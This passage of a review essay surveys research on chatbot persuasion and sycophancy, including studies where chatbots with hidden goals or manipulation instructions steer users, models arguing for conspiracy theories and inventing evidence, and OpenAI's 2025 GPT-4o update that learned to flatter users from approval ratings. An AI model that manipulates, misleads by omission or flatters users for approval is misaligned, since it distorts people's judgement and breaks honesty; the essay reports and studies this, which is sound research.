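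These results may be compatible, because "personalisation" meant different things. A psychological profile might show which kind of appeal will work, as Calo expected, while someone's age and party may show little about that. The comparison cases may also have differed. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to whatever the person tells it, so the 0.43 points are what extra information adds to a conversation that already adapts. A profile might well add more to a one-way message, which cannot adapt in any other way.

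The small effect is still evidence against the fear that chatbots persuade people mainly by using companies' secret files on them.

### Money, health and policy in three countries

People can usually change a political opinion without losing anything. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also tested decisions about money and health, and looked specifically for manipulation. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro.

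Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy studies it was about a national issue, such as reforming farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups:

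- One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive anyone.
- Another talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- A comparison group turned over cards that also favoured one side.

The table shows what percentage of the people who initially leaned the other way changed sides. The percentages are calculated from the participant numbers that Akbulut and colleagues report.

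| Subject | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the odds that someone would change sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards. They were 2.1 times as high in public policy and 1.4 times as high in health. The chatbot without instructions to manipulate did clearly better than the cards in finance and public policy, but not in health. In health, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards.

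Some people also acted on their new opinions. About 60% of those who had talked to either chatbot about finance invested some of a small real-money bonus, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. People who had discussed a policy with a chatbot were somewhat more likely to agree to sign a petition. Donations to a campaign group and willingness to pay for a trial of the supplement did not reliably differ.

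The cards were one-sided too, so these figures compare two ways of hearing one side and do not measure the effect of hearing only one side. They are also only a partial test of conversation against one-way messages, because the cards contained a few short arguments, while a conversation lasted at least five exchanges and could cover anything. The health cards imitated reviews from satisfied or disappointed users, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", and were more persuasive than many of the others, which may partly explain why conversation looks weak in health. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training.

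The researchers suggest that the effect in finance may have been large because talking to the chatbot helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. If so, some of those who changed their minds had learned something. A comparison group that talked to a neutral chatbot would have helped to separate learning from steering.

Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their opinions. American participants strengthened their views on policy more often than British ones, and donated more. But these comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read the cards, so they don't show that chatbots had more influence in one country than in another.

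Manipulating more often did not reliably make a chatbot more persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other chatbot's replies, but the two changed people's minds about equally often. Telling the chatbot to manipulate did make a difference in the health conversations, and it made the chatbot better at strengthening opinions in the finance conversations.

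Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. A language model counted these tactics, and it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases.

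Casting doubt on outside sources could have effects that outlast the conversation. Someone who comes away distrusting newspapers in general has lost one way to find out that the chatbot misled her, which is the kind of damage the conditions claim describes. But the researchers measured participants' views on the policy, not whom they trusted afterwards.

### True arguments that leave something out

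A chatbot can mislead without making false claims. Rand points out in Waldron's article that accurate arguments can do so by omission. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) asks whether such omissions can wrong the listener even when the conclusion is true.

In Breakey's example, Anna wants to convince Bob of her pro-choice view of abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, as long as Anna sincerely believes her conclusion and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold anything back.

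Breakey has three objections to what Anna does. Bob has not agreed to let her choose which evidence he sees, and her strategy would probably fail if he knew about it. She also treats him as someone who can't be trusted to weigh facts. And if he later votes based on his new belief, his vote is less his own.

Anna might reply that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and can look for more information. Breakey answers that Bob does not know he has heard only one side, so he has no reason to look. Anna might also reply that having true beliefs matters more than how Bob formed them. Breakey thinks that in ordinary life good results don't justify overriding someone's autonomy, and that people who decide what others should hear tend to overestimate their own judgement.

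This argument does not apply to every one-sided case. Jurors know that a barrister is arguing for a client, and shoppers know that a salesman is paid to sell. A speaker with only two minutes may also leave out objections to leave time for her best points.

By this standard, Lin's chatbots were more like barristers than like Anna, since participants knew the chatbots would try to persuade them. A person who asks a chatbot for advice at home may have no such warning. Lack of time is also a poor excuse for omissions by a chatbot that can make 22 claims in one conversation. A chatbot told to promote a side that researchers chose at random does not meet Breakey's sincerity condition. This insincerity hardly makes its omissions more acceptable than Anna's, because she at least cares whether Bob ends up with a true belief.

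One-sided argument seems compatible with autonomous judgement when listeners know it is one-sided and can find out what the other side would say. Conversation can help them find out. Suppose a chatbot promotes a charge for driving into the city centre and mentions only that the charge would reduce traffic and pollution. A resident can ask for the strongest objection. If the chatbot explains that some shops may lose customers, she can weigh that for herself. If it changes the subject or gives a weak objection, it is using the conversation to prevent her from weighing the strongest one.

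Breakey also suggests how omission could affect later judgement. Bob loses the chance to make a mistake, discuss it and learn from it. Citing the philosopher Stephen John, Breakey adds that hiding evidence can even strengthen the fault that made hiding it seem necessary. For example, scientists who conceal their disagreements may encourage the public's naive belief that good scientists never disagree, which would make people more likely to misjudge the next disagreement they hear about. Omission could plausibly erode judgement in this way, but missing one lesson is much less serious than losing an ability, and Breakey offers no measurements.

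### Into and out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive abilities might help people think better. In 2024 Thomas Costello and co-authors reported that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. People who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their views. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to someone who doubts the moon landings about the particular photograph that bothers her. Waldron describes a later study in which the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests they found the arguments convincing and were not merely deferring to a computer.

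Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then used the method in both directions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for it or against it. In the first three experiments, all with GPT-4o, belief changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

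| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at spreading belief in these theories as at reducing it, although 91% of them were false. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. The researchers think people cannot check claims during a conversation and so respond to anything that looks like a fact.

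Telling the chatbot to be accurate removed about two thirds of the effect in favour of the theories and left the effect against them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot didn't do so, and often argued against it. But belief still rose by 4.6 points overall, because a chatbot can arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. The omissions that worry Breakey can therefore have measurable effects.

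The fourth experiment used newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. How developers train a chatbot evidently has a large effect on whether it misleads people.

Some results suggest that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. In the fourth, conversations against the theories greatly reduced people's willingness to post in favour of them, while conversations promoting the theories did much less to increase it.

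Corrections worked too. When misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, their belief fell below its original level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99%, and fell to 10% after the correction, in one sitting. The final drop was partly sensible, since the participant had just learned of the deception. But such large swings in both directions could also mean that people tend to believe whichever chatbot they talked to last.

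Having fewer false beliefs is an improvement, but it does not show that someone has become better at judging evidence. The closest thing to a test of that is an exploratory finding from the first experiment that conversations against one theory also reduced belief in other theories nobody had mentioned, while conversations in favour of one increased belief in the others.

A person who learned to examine evidence might well become more doubtful of other conspiracy theories, but so might one who learned only that such theories are disreputable. Researchers could tell them apart by presenting a mixture of real and imaginary conspiracies. The first person should still believe that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking, whereas the second might reject that as well.

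After misleading conversations, people became more credulous about theories that the chatbot had not discussed, which is closer to what the erosion claim predicts. But the researchers measured this soon afterwards, and it could reflect a passing mood of suspicion or a general belief that governments lie. The political studies included follow-ups after a month, but these measured whether the same opinions had lasted and did not test people's judgement on new questions. Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions and choices only about the subject under discussion.

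Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. If chatbot use steadily weakened people's judgement, one might expect frequent users to be easier to persuade. This is weak evidence, however, because people who were already sceptical may differ from others in how often they use chatbots and what for.

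### Hidden sponsors and visible tactics

A chatbot that slips advertisements into its answers appears to be giving advice when it is also selling something. Research described on the website AIhub in May 2026 suggests that most people probably would not notice.

The finance and health studies by Akbulut and colleagues came close to testing this. Participants believed they were trying out an investment or health service, while the chatbot secretly promoted one product. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective. In finance the average was about 3.5, leaning towards agreement. They agreed more strongly, at 3.8, that its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In health, where the chatbot persuaded fewer people, the average for balance was only about 2.5. Many of the finance participants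 apparently mistook promotion for impartial advice, and people seem to have been more suspicious where the chatbot was less persuasive.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether it helps to point out manipulation as it happens. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful goal. Some of them used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies, explains the tactics and hidden incentives behind them, and tracks them through the conversation. The beliefs of those who used it moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of those who didn't.

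An earlier trial with 12 people helps explain why the labels were useful. One participant had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me" without knowing how, and the labels made this clearer. Participants had little interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

Participants who saw the labels also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and reliable. They were right to in this experiment, because the chatbot was working against them. But, as with the children warned about commercials, someone who distrusted everything would have done just as well. A better test of judgement would include an honest chatbot, and perhaps some honest replies with mistaken labels. Such mistakes are likely in practice, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues used to count tactics often gave different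 answers from people in difficult cases. An interface also needs information about a hidden incentive to reveal it, and a company that sells recommendations may not disclose that information.

The 78% figure measures how well people resisted while they had help. It doesn't show whether they learned to recognise the tactics or came to rely on the labels, much as De Haan and Linde's participants kept following defaults that were no longer good. Researchers could test this by removing the labels a few weeks later and having people discuss an unfamiliar subject with two chatbots, one honest and one manipulative.

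## 2025 onwards: chatbots that agree with their users

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a set position. In ordinary use, the person usually brings a view and the chatbot tends to agree with it. If a woman asks whether she was right to skip her brother's wedding, the chatbot may tell her that she was protecting her peace of mind. Nobody told it to promote that conclusion, and it would probably have praised her for going if she had gone.

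Sycophancy is hard to classify as manipulation because it doesn't steer people towards an outcome that someone else has chosen. It could still damage their judgement by making them more confident than their reasons justify, keeping objections from reaching them, or, over time, leaving them less able to think of objections themselves. Researchers have studied the first kind of damage much more than the last.

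### How training rewards agreement

A language model learns to write by predicting text, and its developers then train it further to be useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes part of this further training. The model writes answers to a question, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

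Suppose a man asks a chatbot for comments on his plan to open a bakery between two existing bakeries. The chatbot could praise his courage or ask how he will compete. If users give praise a thumbs-up slightly more often, training on many thousands of conversations will favour praise. This resembles the meditation app whose software learned to use guilt to get people to open it, except that the chatbot is trained to get approval.

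Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, accept earlier findings that models learn to agree with users because agreement gets better ratings, but they add other possible causes. A model may interpret a user's guess as a request to confirm it, or it may continue the conversation in the way that best fits what the user has already said.

The best-documented failure began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first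 statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

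Users' approval was a poor test, because they would also have approved of a more flattering model. Crisp made the same objection to Arrington, who had cited his satisfaction with products he kept buying as evidence that advertising respected his autonomy.

### How often chatbots do it now

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical or mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. The study deliberately put pressure on the models, which are now old.

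Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations, drawn from a sample of a million, in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude had pushed back where it should, kept praise in proportion and spoken frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was also higher when the user had argued with Claude, at 18% compared with 9%.

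Relationships are a difficult subject because the chatbot has only the user's account. Some users wanted Claude to agree that their partner was at fault. Others wanted it to interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest, and it did.

Anthropic wrote artificial training conversations based on the ways people had pushed back. The model wrote two answers to each, and another copy of the model graded them. The next version, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that began with real conversations where earlier versions had given in. It improved on other subjects too. Anthropic does not credit the new training with all of the improvement, because much else changed between the two versions.

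Simple instructions can also help. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people's preference for agreeable chatbots, describes a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which an instruction not merely to agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that endorsed a delusion.

However, a chatbot that agrees less does not always show better judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Discouraging every would-be baker is no more informative than encouraging them all. A chatbot that resists its users may also still comply with the businesses that deploy it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something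 false when a company instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

### What three agreements are worth

An invented example shows why agreement can mislead even a careful person. Priya runs a shop and is 50% confident that her idea to stop selling furniture is right. She believes an honest adviser would agree with her 80% of the time if the idea is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. She asks a chatbot three times, and it agrees each time.

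If Priya takes the chatbot for an honest adviser, each agreement multiplies her estimate of the odds that she is right by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. Three agreements multiply it by about 19, which raises her confidence from 50% to 95%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, it would have agreed whether or not her idea was right, so its agreement is not evidence and her confidence should still be 50%.

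Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot always agrees. If the idea is right, the chance of three agreements is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 75.6%. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 51.4%. Her confidence rises only to about 60%. The table shows what happens if she keeps asking.

| Number of agreements | Priya trusts the chatbot | Priya gives even odds that it always agrees |
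|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 53% |

After ten agreements, the suspicious Priya is less confident than she was after two, because an honest adviser would probably have objected to something by then.

If the chatbot was honest all along, its three agreements should have raised her confidence to 95%, but her suspicion made her discard most of that information. In this way, sycophantic chatbots can make honest ones less useful. She can still learn from disagreement, since it would rule out a chatbot that always agrees. If the chatbot had first told her to keep the furniture, her confidence should have fallen to 22% whether or not she had been suspicious.

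The example assumes that the three agreements are independent. But a chatbot that has already agreed may repeat itself, particularly if it can see the earlier conversation. If it does, even an honest adviser's second and third agreements might add little to the first, and Priya should stay close to 73%.

### When good reasoning leads to delusion

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells his story from the *New York Times*. It also cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 such cases, and news reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

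These cases don't establish how often chatbots cause delusions. Torres had no history of mental illness, but ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and some people develop delusions without using a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could produce a delusional belief in someone who reasoned perfectly.

Their answer comes from a computer simulation. The user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her confidence exactly as the laws of probability require. She wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she begins at 50%. Each round of conversation then has the same steps:

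1. She states an opinion. The more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and will invent a fact if necessary.
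4. She updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false claim. With these settings, a user who believes her chatbot is impartial reaches that confidence once she has heard 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one.

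Users almost never became deluded with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic only 10% of the time. When it was always sycophantic, half of them became deluded, and whether a user did depended on the first opinion she happened to express. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without trying to please, did less damage at every level, so false information was only part of the problem. The sycophantic chatbot also presented users' own opinions back to them as evidence, which made them more likely to state those opinions again.

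Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to report. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of reporting a fact that supports it. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts can choose between two, and the chance that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Breakey's worry about true arguments that leave something out also applies here, although this chatbot, unlike Anna, has no particular view to promote.

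The researchers also warned the user. She now knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how often this one behaved that way, which she tried to estimate during the conversation. Like the suspicious Priya, she did much better. She could detect very sycophantic chatbots, but moderately sycophantic ones still misled her more often than an impartial one did, and those that told only the truth were the hardest to detect.

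That remaining danger is small, however, because probability theory limits it. This user starts at even odds and is right about how her source might behave, so she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood no more than about one time in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely. The naive user has no such protection, because she is wrong about her source. The simulation therefore supports the claim that people need to know about sycophancy much more strongly than the claim that knowing about it doesn't help.

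Real people may not use the knowledge so well. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Real people also have other sources, such as newspapers and doctors, that the simulated user lacks. Torres became more like the simulated user when he cut off his family.

### Examples that always fit

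Batista and Griffiths built a simpler model and then tested it on people. The user in their model is also an ideal Bayesian. She forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells it to the chatbot, which replies with examples drawn from a world in which her hypothesis is true. She mistakes them for examples from the real world.

She will become more and more confident, but users as a group will learn nothing. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all the hypotheses users might state and all the examples they might receive, confidence in any hypothesis *h* after a new example is the same as it was before:

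E[p(*h* | old evidence, new example)] = p(*h* | old evidence)

This happens because the examples contain only what the users already believed. If 100 people each give the correct hypothesis a 30% chance, then after long conversations about 30 will be nearly certain of the truth and about 70 nearly certain of something false. All of them will feel they have learned a great deal, but the 30 will be right only because they guessed right at the start.

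The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Each of 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how likely their guess was to be correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence.

The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. For someone who had guessed "goes up by two", one version looked for a sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Another looked for a sequence that broke the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third took sequences from a random list of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed. All the sequences followed the true rule, so nobody received a false example.

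| The chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

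The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one instructed to confirm users' guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they knew it, and their confidence fell sharply. That drop is a good sign, because confidence in proportion to the evidence is one of the competencies that autonomous judgement requires.

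The comparison between confirming and contradicting guesses is less clear. Contradiction certainly made people less confident, but the difference in how many found the rule could easily have been due to chance. Dropout also differed between the groups, with about 16% of those who saw random sequences never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

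The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and nobody was deeply attached to their guesses about even numbers. The study also ended with the puzzle. If the researchers had given everyone a second one to solve without a chatbot, they could have tested whether the people who kept getting confirmation had become worse at looking for evidence that they were wrong.

### People who were in the wrong

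People take many of their quarrels to chatbots, and quarrels, unlike puzzles, often have no correct answer for a chatbot to hide. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot approves of the user's conduct and not just of a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply is socially sycophantic even though it contradicts her, because it approves of what she did.

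They first compared 11 models with human judgements and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. The paper gives the gap for these requests as 48%, which seems to mean percentage points, because its chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. If so, the models endorsed about 87%.

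The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. A chatbot that chose at random would have sided with them about as often, so telling agreeableness from poor judgement also requires knowing how often the models condemn people whom the forum had cleared. The models endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

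Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the differences between participants who received approval and those who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

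| | First imagined dilemma study (804 people) | Second imagined dilemma study (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see the conflict.

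Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the first and third experiments were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the approving chatbot as fair or objective. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted a human more than an AI, but the reply affected their judgement just as much either way. Labelling advice as coming from a chatbot would therefore probably not protect anyone.

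In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues had reported similar effects on people's general opinions. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to rate themselves as more intelligent, empathetic and "better than average", and they too preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

### What a friend would have said

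In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin, who also worked on the British study of political persuasion, objects to the conclusion that many readers drew from the *Science* paper. Tappin agrees that Cheng and colleagues measured the difference between two kinds of chatbot well, but argues that people who didn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel would rarely ask strangers on Reddit. They would ask a spouse or a friend, or think it over alone, and a loyal friend may be at least as sycophantic as any chatbot.

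The critical chatbot is also an odd comparison case, because few people have a friend who responds as it does. In one experiment, researchers instructed it to speak as someone who "views the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

In the study of real conflicts, people who had talked to the critical chatbot rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and those who had talked to the approving one at about 5.2. The study had no neutral group, so the difference could come from approval, criticism or both. If people who had simply thought about the quarrel for ten minutes would also have rated themselves at 5.2, then approval changed nothing and the whole difference came from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

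It is also unclear who was right in the participants' real conflicts. Forum users had judged the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot told to condemn them would have made their judgement worse.

Tappin's objection is strong against the claim that chatbots have made people more self-righteous than they would otherwise be, but it is weaker as a defence of sycophancy. If a company can build a chatbot that asks what the brother might have felt about the wedding, then the approving chatbot is worse for its users than one they could have had. Friends' approval also has limits that a chatbot's may not, because a friend who hears about the same quarrel for the fifth time will probably object, and she may know the brother.

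Friends can still reinforce each other's worst ideas. Chandra and colleagues mention research on teenagers who repeatedly validate one another's gloomy thoughts and become more anxious or depressed. It therefore matters what chatbots replace, but there is little evidence about this. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of the people who asked for guidance mentioned also seeking support elsewhere. The transcripts could not show whom the others would have asked without a chatbot.

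### Pleasant talk and changed opinions

A voice experiment from October 2026 suggests that an agreeable manner and influence do not always go together. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The chatbot argued in some conversations that feminism had not gone far enough, argued in others that it had gone too far, and in the rest had no instructions to take a side. A comparison group recorded their views without talking to anyone, which is closer to the comparison Tappin asks for.

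Compared with that group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the chatbot argued for that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite. When the chatbot had no assigned position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The chatbot apparently leaned towards that side by default, since one that only echoed its users would not have shifted the average in one direction.

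The chatbot was also sycophantic in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and 87% of the others, as classified by another language model that the researchers had checked against human coders. Sycophancy was not associated with how much people's opinions changed, whatever they had thought beforehand. But people who had experienced it thought that the chatbot agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

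This evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's position but not its sycophancy, and too few conversations lacked sycophancy for a useful comparison with those that had it. They also counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it disagreed but softened every disagreement until it was barely noticeable, which is partly a matter of politeness.

Still, the result fits one of Cheng's. In the first of the imagined dilemma studies, half the replies were warm and human-sounding and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right, but the chatbot's approval made a large difference. Perhaps people change their minds because of what a chatbot endorses, and a friendly tone mainly affects how much they like it.

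People may be unable to tell from their impression of a conversation whether it has influenced them. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by only about a quarter of the people who disagreed, and it often changed the subject. Participants still found it about as persuasive as the version that argued the other side with more evidence.

### Whether flattery without a plan is manipulation

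A courtier who praises the king's poetry to get an estate is manipulating him, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted GPT-4o to fuel its users' anger. Whether the chatbot manipulated anyone therefore depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent, which is disputed. If training can give a model an aim, one trained to win approval shows roughly the indifference to reasons that Klenk counts as manipulation.

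It is also unclear whether sycophancy fits the working definition of manipulation as leading someone to respond badly to reasons. Chandra's simulated user responds perfectly to her evidence and ends up deluded, much as Gretel reasoned soundly from the lie about the restaurant. In both cases, the definition applies only if a person's reasons are the facts rather than the evidence she has.

A company's responsibility is easier to judge. If it knows that agreement raises its ratings and knows what agreement does to users, but keeps it for the ratings, it is exploiting a weakness in their judgement, and it matters little whether the software had a plan. By its own account, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 release, so it could not claim to have been unaware of the risk, only to have missed how sycophantic that update was.

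### False confidence, missing critics or a weaker mind

The evidence for false confidence is good. In the even-number experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers, and the models show how this can happen even when the user reasons correctly. This evidence supports the claim about single decisions, since each result concerns a particular rule or quarrel.

The argument about lost criticism is more philosophical. Turner and Eisikovits argued in 2026 that sycophancy does moral as well as epistemic harm. A man who is told he was right to ignore a sick friend may form a false belief and also go on ignoring the friend. The psychologist Anat Perry has similarly defended social friction, the objections and awkward moments through which people learn to see other points of view and take responsibility for what they do. This is a version of the conditions claim, and it is most convincing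 where the chatbot has replaced someone who would have objected, so Tappin's question about what chatbots replace matters here as well.

Children may be a special case, as they were for Lippke. An adult who has been wrong in many arguments knows what being wrong is like and can imagine the other side when no one presents it. A twelve-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot that sides with her has had less practice at imagining the other side.

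Nobody has yet shown that sycophancy weakens the ability to judge. The closest evidence is a finding by Rathje and colleagues that people rated their own intelligence more highly after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Flattery may make people trust their judgement too much, whereas gaslighting makes them trust it too little. As with gaslighting, the error would also affect their judgement on questions the flatterer never mentioned. For example, someone who thinks she is an unusually good judge of character will check fewer references. But the participants rated themselves just after a brief conversation, and the effect may not last.

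Chatbots that agree with their users may also weaken judgement by giving people less practice at using it. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People whose views were challenged wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. Those whose views were validated enjoyed themselves more and were keener to return. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

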